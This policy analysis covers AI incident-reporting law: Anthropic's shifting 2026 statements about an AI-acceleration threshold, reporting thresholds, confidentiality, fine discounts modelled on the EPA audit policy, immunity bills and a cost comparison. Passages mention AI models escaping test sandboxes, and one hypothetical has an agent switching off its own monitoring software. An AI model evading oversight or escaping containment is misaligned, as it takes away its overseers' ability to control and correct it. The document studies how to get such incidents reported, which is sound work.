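Hedged wording protects a company only until the problem it warns about occurs. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, over reports that described security failures as a possibility when Google already knew of a flaw that had exposed users' data. A developer that tells investors it might cross a safety threshold therefore has to keep checking whether it has already crossed it.

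Anthropic's statements about its own threshold changed quickly that autumn. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares the last two statements in this table and points out that both can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Had AI doubled the pace of progress? |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public Risk Report | Not yet |
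| August | Private version | Probably not, but plausibly |
| 2 November | First amendment to the share filing | Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's review of the August report | Plausibly by mid-July |
| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | Not because of this model, though Anthropic was uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold |

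Securities liability could explain why the filing went from "may imminently meet" to "met" in eight days. If Anthropic had sold shares on the first wording while believing the second, buyers would have had an obvious complaint. But METR published its findings in between, and Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic must have known much of what METR would report before 5 November, since it had to decide what to redact, so even the first amendment may reflect METR's work. The company's own estimates were also rising, and in September it had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. We can't tell from the order of events how much of the change was due to securities law, outside pressure or new evidence.

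Anthropic worded even the November admission carefully, telling investors that it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

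## Rule designs that reduce withholding

Fear of being sued over an omission may have made Anthropic more candid with investors. Legislators who want developers to report more incidents can apply the same pressure by raising the penalties for not reporting. They can also make reports safer to file or make it harder for developers to avoid learning about incidents. Each of these measures changes a different part of the earlier decision model, so a rule that corrects one distortion may leave another in place or make it worse.

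### Clear thresholds with examples

A vague threshold leads some companies to report trivial events and others to stay silent about serious ones. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) compared the difficulty of defining "critical safety incident" with that of defining reportable incidents under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act. Congress passed that law in 2022, and four years later the definition was still not settled.

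A legislature can remove much of the doubt about what to report by listing events that developers must always report and events they never have to. For example, a law might require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment and reaches an outside network, but not when it tries and fails. The agency in charge could then add examples as new cases came up.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would simplify the threshold by dropping conditions. It has the same four categories as the state laws, but theft of a model's weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads "loss of control" to include any model that breaks out of its sandbox, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. On that reading, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face attack. The bill has three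 Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it went to committee in July.

Even a simple list of incidents needs a rule for counting them. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, ask when an incident begins and ends, and whether a failure that recurs is one incident or many. If the law doesn't specify this, one developer could file a single report about 80 escapes while another files 80 reports.

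Proposals differ on how broad the reporting threshold should be. Arnold and Llerena want developers to report whatever is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and security failures. They object that current laws make a company decide whether an incident shows increased risk before reporting it, when the report is supposed to help answer that question. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Newsom, recommended starting with a narrowly defined set of harms. It warned that overly broad criteria in other fields had sometimes buried the important reports.

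The two positions are closer than they look, because Bommasani and colleagues also wanted the agency to review its criteria often and widen them if necessary. California's narrow criteria, which took effect in January 2026, arguably did not cover the Hugging Face attack. A longer list of specific events would probably work better than a general test of what might interest officials, which would be as vague as the wording it replaced.

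### A short notice before the full report

Developers often have to report before they know what happened. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when quick reporting would interfere with containing an incident, the law should require only a simple notice, followed by a thorough report once the incident is over or when officials ask for one. The notice could give the time, the model involved, whether the danger continues and whom to call. It would leave out cause and fault, so it would be of little use to someone suing the company.

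Under a similar arrangement in American environmental law, companies that disclose their own violations to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can write that they "may have" broken the law, without admitting that they did (EPA, 2021). A company can therefore file before its lawyers agree on whether it broke the law.

However, some notices will concern events that turn out to be harmless, and a company may never follow a notice with anything useful. The second report therefore needs its own deadline and a list of required contents. Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face attack would be a good start for that list: how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. But the answers would also help a plaintiff, so a short first notice only postpones the fear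 of follow-on liability.

### Confidential reports and published totals

Confidentiality protects trade secrets and reduces the embarrassment of reporting. Bommasani and colleagues would let the government keep reports confidential but share anonymized findings with other developers that could benefit. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies combine and anonymize some of their reports, so that no company suffers for looking for problems. They recommend sharing the information with federal agencies and close allies rather than keeping it in one state office.

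The public would see only totals, which are hard to interpret without knowing how much developers used their models. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with self-driving cars. California requires every company testing them on public roads to report its collisions, and the state also records how many miles the cars drive themselves, so researchers can calculate collisions per mile. A database built from news stories contained only 75 incidents over more than ten years, and the stories appeared on average 170 days after the event. A rise in that count might mean that the cars had become more dangerous, that they were driving more or that more journalists were covering them.

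An AI regulator could similarly publish the number of escapes per million hours of work by AI agents. Developers may consider their hours of use a commercial secret, but the regulator could combine hours across companies before publishing.

### Keeping the report out of court

A plaintiff can still obtain a confidential report through discovery. A law could prevent this by barring anyone from demanding the report, or drafts written only to prepare it, or using them as evidence in a civil case against the developer. The same clause would still let plaintiffs obtain the logs, messages and test results behind the report and question the people involved. It should also require the developer to preserve that evidence, and withdraw the protection from a report that is knowingly false.

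Legal protection for what developers report would reduce *L*, the expected follow-on liability, and encourage fuller reports. The best evidence that such protection matters comes from aviation, where reporting fell sharply after the FAA revoked its early promise of immunity. Nobody has tested such protection on AI developers.

American states went further in environmental law. The brewer Coors audited its Colorado plant and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) reports that the state would never have known about the emissions without the audit. After cases like this, states began to protect companies' audits. By August 2001, 25 states kept audit documents out of court, and 20 of those also offered immunity for some violations. The EPA called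 such laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take regulatory powers away from states that adopted them.

The EPA's concern was reasonable, because an audit may contain the only measurements of a leak. A law that protected a developer's whole investigation could hide the facts in the same way. Protecting only the explanation written for the regulator avoids most of that danger, though it makes lawsuits slower and more expensive for people with a good claim. Companies and plaintiffs would also dispute which documents were drafts of that explanation and which were ordinary engineering notes.

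### A lower penalty for reporting promptly

A government can encourage offenders to report themselves without lowering the expected fine for the offence. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) model people who can gain a benefit *b* from an act that harms others. The government examines each person with probability *p* and fines the offenders it finds *s*. If nobody can self-report, people commit the act when *b* is at least the expected fine, *p* × *s*.

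The government then offers a lower fine, *r*, to anyone who reports the act before an examination. An offender accepts if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*. If the government sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, committing the act costs the same as before, so the same people commit it. They now all report it, and the government saves the cost of examining them.

The harder an offence is to detect, the larger the discount for self-reporting has to be. If the fine is $1 million and the government catches one offender in ten, someone who self-reports should pay $100,000. If it catches only one in a hundred, they should pay $10,000. Forgiving the whole fine would be too generous, because people could plan to commit the offence, report it and pay nothing. Kaplow and Shavell thought that real discounts were often too small to persuade anyone to report.

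Self-reporting has other advantages in the model. Offenders who dislike risk prefer a small but certain fine to a chance of a large one, and early reports can limit the damage from accidents such as toxic spills. But processing reports costs money, and some people don't know they have broken a rule, so they can't report it. The government may also save nothing if it needs the same number of inspectors anyway, as when police watch a road for speeding drivers.

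The model leaves out lawsuits by third parties, which matter a great deal to an AI developer. In California the incident itself isn't an offence, but it may reveal that a large developer broke its own safety framework, which carries a fine of up to $1 million. If the state would discover one such breach in ten, a developer facing the maximum fine would expect to pay $100,000 by staying silent. If a report costs $20,000 to prepare and adds $150,000 in expected lawsuit costs (*L*), as in the earlier example, the developer would stay silent even if the state forgave the whole fine. If the law barred the report from being used in court and *L* fell to $50,000, the developer would report as long as the reduced fine was below $30,000. Reducing the fine may therefore do little to encourage reporting unless the law also limits the risk from lawsuits.

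### The EPA's audit policy

The EPA has offered such a discount since 1995. Its fines have two parts, one based on the seriousness of the violation and another that takes back what the company saved by breaking the law. According to EPA's Audit Policy, the agency cancels the first part for a company that meets nine conditions:

- it found the violation through an audit or a system for managing compliance;
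- it wasn't carrying out monitoring that the law required;
- it told the EPA within 21 days;
- it did so before the government would probably have found out, either by itself or from someone else;
- it corrected the violation, usually within 60 days;
- it took steps to prevent a recurrence;
- it had no recent record of similar violations;
- the violation didn't cause serious harm, create an imminent danger or breach an existing order;
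- it cooperated with the agency.

A company that meets every condition except the first gets a 75 per cent reduction. The EPA also won't recommend criminal prosecution if the company meets the relevant conditions, and it doesn't routinely ask for audit reports. The EPA can still take back the money the company saved by not complying, so that a polluter doesn't gain an advantage over competitors that obeyed the law.

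The EPA says that companies disclosed violations at nearly 28,000 facilities between 1995 and 2020 under its policy of reducing penalties for self-reporting. In fewer than a dozen cases, it refused a reduction because the violation involved serious harm or imminent danger. The policy was clearly popular, but these figures don't measure how much pollution it uncovered.

Pfaff and colleagues compared what companies disclosed between 1994 and 1999 with what the EPA found through ordinary enforcement.

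| Type of violation | Disclosed under the policy | Found by ordinary enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting and record-keeping | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| Other, including emissions | 8.5% | 83.0% |

In one group of 600 disclosed violations, 511 were failures by the telephone company GTE to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulfuric acid. A paperwork violation can be dangerous, since firefighters need to know what is in a building, so Pfaff and colleagues also compared the fines the EPA would have charged before any discount. This comparison also suggested that the disclosed violations were relatively minor.

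Companies may have hidden their worst violations because a discount on the fine didn't protect them from lawsuits or the cost of repairs. The policy's conditions probably contributed too, since factories must monitor many of their emissions by law, and violations they discover that way usually don't qualify for the discount. The policy produced many reports, but the comparison gives little reason to think it revealed much serious pollution.

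Later research was more favourable. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted their attention away from those firms, which let them concentrate on others. But an earlier working version of the paper found strong evidence of these effects only at facilities with clean records, and none at facilities with a history of problems. A regulator could therefore be making a mistake if it relaxed its scrutiny of every AI developer that disclosed something.

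### Punishing concealment more than honest error

If a company faces the same fine for hiding an incident as for misjudging one, it has reason to report everything that might count. A law could instead reserve heavy penalties for developers that knew they had to report and didn't. A developer that wrote down a reasonable explanation for not reporting at the time would pay little or nothing. HIPAA's tiers of fines make a similar distinction between ignorance and wilful neglect.

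The written explanation would need protection in court, or lawyers would advise against writing it. Some developers would also use the defence dishonestly by writing a plausible explanation for every incident they wanted to hide. An auditor could check for this by comparing a sample of the explanations with the logs.

Other American laws already punish failure to report separately from the original harm. Kaplow and Shavell mention drivers who leave the scene of an accident and companies that fail to report a release of hazardous substances. In their basic model, the best penalty for not reporting is the largest one possible, because offenders then report and the government never has to impose it. That conclusion is weaker when officials make mistakes, because they will punish some innocent people. Under a vague reporting duty, such mistakes would be common, and high fines would produce the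 defensive reports that Takáts described in banking.

Recent federal proposals rely on daily fines. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, says that some violations of the FRONTIER Act could cost up to $1 million a day. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the same maximum in another draft, the Great American AI Act. A developer that hid an incident for 60 days could then owe up to $60 million. Even with a 1 per cent chance of discovery, the expected fine would be $600,000, far more than the $170,000 cost of reporting in the earlier example. Courts might impose much less, but a daily fine also gives a developer that stayed silent at first a financial reason to come forward.

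The office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors, says the bill would create a single national standard. A developer would have to prepare only one report. It would also no longer face separate fines from three states for hiding the same incident, but the maximum federal fine could easily be as large as those fines combined.

### A minimum duty to test

None of these measures helps if a developer doesn't know about an incident. Arnold and Llerena point out that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it, companies have reason to do the assessment badly or skip it. A law could require developers to test every frontier model for certain behaviours, such as evading monitoring, before using it internally and at regular intervals afterwards. It could also require them to keep logs for a fixed period and have someone review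 a sample of them.

Automated monitoring alone would miss many incidents, so employees and customers also need a way to report what they see. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Bommasani and colleagues recommend combining compulsory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users.

A legal duty to test would conflict with a fine discount modelled on the EPA's. The EPA still reduces the fine if the law required the company to report the violation, but usually not if the law required the monitoring that revealed it. If an AI law copied that condition and also made testing compulsory, developers would get no discount for the most important discoveries. A better rule would reward prompt reporting however the developer found the problem, and fine developers separately for skipping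 required tests.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from compulsory reporting by testing a model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This would encourage testing, but the exemption shouldn't cover incidents like the one at Hugging Face, which happened during a test of an unreleased model. Tests of hacking ability can be dangerous, so a law that requires them would also have to set standards for containment. Developers might also treat the required tests as a checklist and neglect risks that aren't on it.

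### A recipient that doesn't enforce

People may report more to an agency that can't punish them, as pilots do with NASA. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents, along with a voluntary, anonymized database at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that mainly develops technical standards. Developers could report near misses and minor failures to the database, where they have less to lose by being honest.

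Most current laws and bills combine, to some extent, the roles of receiving reports and penalizing developers. Illinois developers, for example, must report to the attorney general, who can also sue them. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would send reports to the Secretary of Commerce. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, but developers might not trust the separation between the two roles if the department also imposed fines.

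A separate recipient may also lack the power to act on what it learns. Arnold and Llerena warn that society gets little in return for the cost of reporting if the information goes to an office with limited authority. Processing the reports is also expensive. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that compulsory reports of cyber incidents will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they think the benefits are probably far greater. They also note that compliance can be low even when reporting is compulsory, as with reports of bad reactions to vaccines.

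### Immunity in exchange for disclosure

Two bills would protect developers much more than a discount or a rule of evidence would. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced one of them, the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, in June 2025. It covers AI products that licensed professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve their clients. The developer would be liable for a product's error only if it had acted recklessly or deliberately.

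In return, the developer would have to publish a "model card" describing the product's training data, tests and limitations, and a "model specification" including the hidden instructions that shape its behaviour. The developer could redact trade secrets only if they were unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing. It would also have to warn professionals about known ways the product fails.

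The bill has a sensible way of keeping this information current. A developer that discovers a new and serious kind of failure has 30 days to update its documents. If it misses the deadline and the delay causes harm, it loses its immunity for that product. But the deadline starts only when the developer discovers the failure, so a developer could protect itself by not looking hard for failures. Under the bill's definition, a model card must be at least as rigorous as those of industry peers, which wouldn't help much if those peers also looked for few failures and published little.

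The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444, 2026) would have given developers broader protection in exchange for less information. It would have shielded them from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, if they hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and a report on the model, and had followed the protocol before release. The bill didn't require developers to keep following the protocol after release or to report incidents, and it let them redact proprietary information without explaining why.

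California already makes large developers publish a safety framework without giving them immunity. Illinois's SB 3444 would have granted immunity, a large concession, in return for documents the state could simply have required. *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the bill, and *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (PPC Land) reports that critics found it unusually permissive. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on 22 May (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Six weeks later the governor signed SB 315, which requires incident reports and audits.

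The main objection to both bills is that they would leave injured people without a remedy. Under the RISE Act a patient could still sue a doctor who relied on a faulty AI product, but would get nothing if the doctor had used it reasonably. Under SB 3444 the victims of a catastrophe would have had to prove recklessness, which is much harder than proving carelessness. A developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe even if it were liable, which is a reason to make it buy insurance rather than limit its liability.

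Immunity can also make developers less careful. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would remove a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 billion in damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so a developer that had to pay for the damage would buy the safeguard. With immunity, it might save the $2 million and leave others to bear the risk. The exception for recklessness would prevent this only if the developer thought a court would call that choice reckless. Concern for its reputation might also persuade it to buy the safeguard.

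A narrower shield could increase disclosure while limiting victims' claims less. Independent researchers sometimes avoid testing AI models because a developer's terms of service forbid it and the developer could ban or sue them. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour for this work, an idea Bommasani and colleagues support. The safe harbour would protect the people who find a flaw, while the developer would remain liable for the harm the flaw caused.

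### One incident under four rules

Suppose an AI agent working inside a company switches off the software that monitors it, and nobody outside notices. As in the earlier example, the developer sees a 10 per cent chance that the state will discover its silence and impose a $1 million fine, and a report costs $20,000 to prepare. A lawsuit would cost the developer $5 million, with a 2 per cent chance of one if it stays silent and a 5 per cent chance if it reports. Unlike the earlier example, this one counts the risk of a lawsuit even when the developer stays silent.

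Each of the other three rules changes one number from the first.

| Rule | What changes | Expected cost of silence | Expected cost of reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine only | Nothing | $200,000 | $270,000 |
| Larger fine | The fine rises to $3 million | $400,000 | $270,000 |
| Report kept out of court | The chance of a lawsuit after a report falls to 3% | $200,000 | $170,000 |
| Immunity for developers that report | The chance of a lawsuit after a report falls to zero | $200,000 | $20,000 |

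The developer stays silent under the first rule and reports under the other three. Immunity gives it by far the strongest reason to report, but also leaves it with little reason to prevent the incident. If $100,000 of better containment would have prevented the incident, it would have been worth buying under the first three rules, where the incident costs the developer at least $170,000 whether or not it reports. With immunity the incident costs only $20,000, so the developer would rather let it happen and report it. Keeping the report out of court also weakens care slightly, since a $180,000 precaution would be worth buying under the first rule but not under the third.

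If the chance of discovery is 1 per cent instead of 10, only immunity still leads the developer to report. The larger fine works once that chance passes about 5.7 per cent, and keeping the report out of court works above 7 per cent. Combining the two works above about 2.3 per cent, and the developer would still find it worthwhile to spend the $100,000 on containment. Requiring developers to keep logs and let an inspector read them could raise the chance of discovery to that level.
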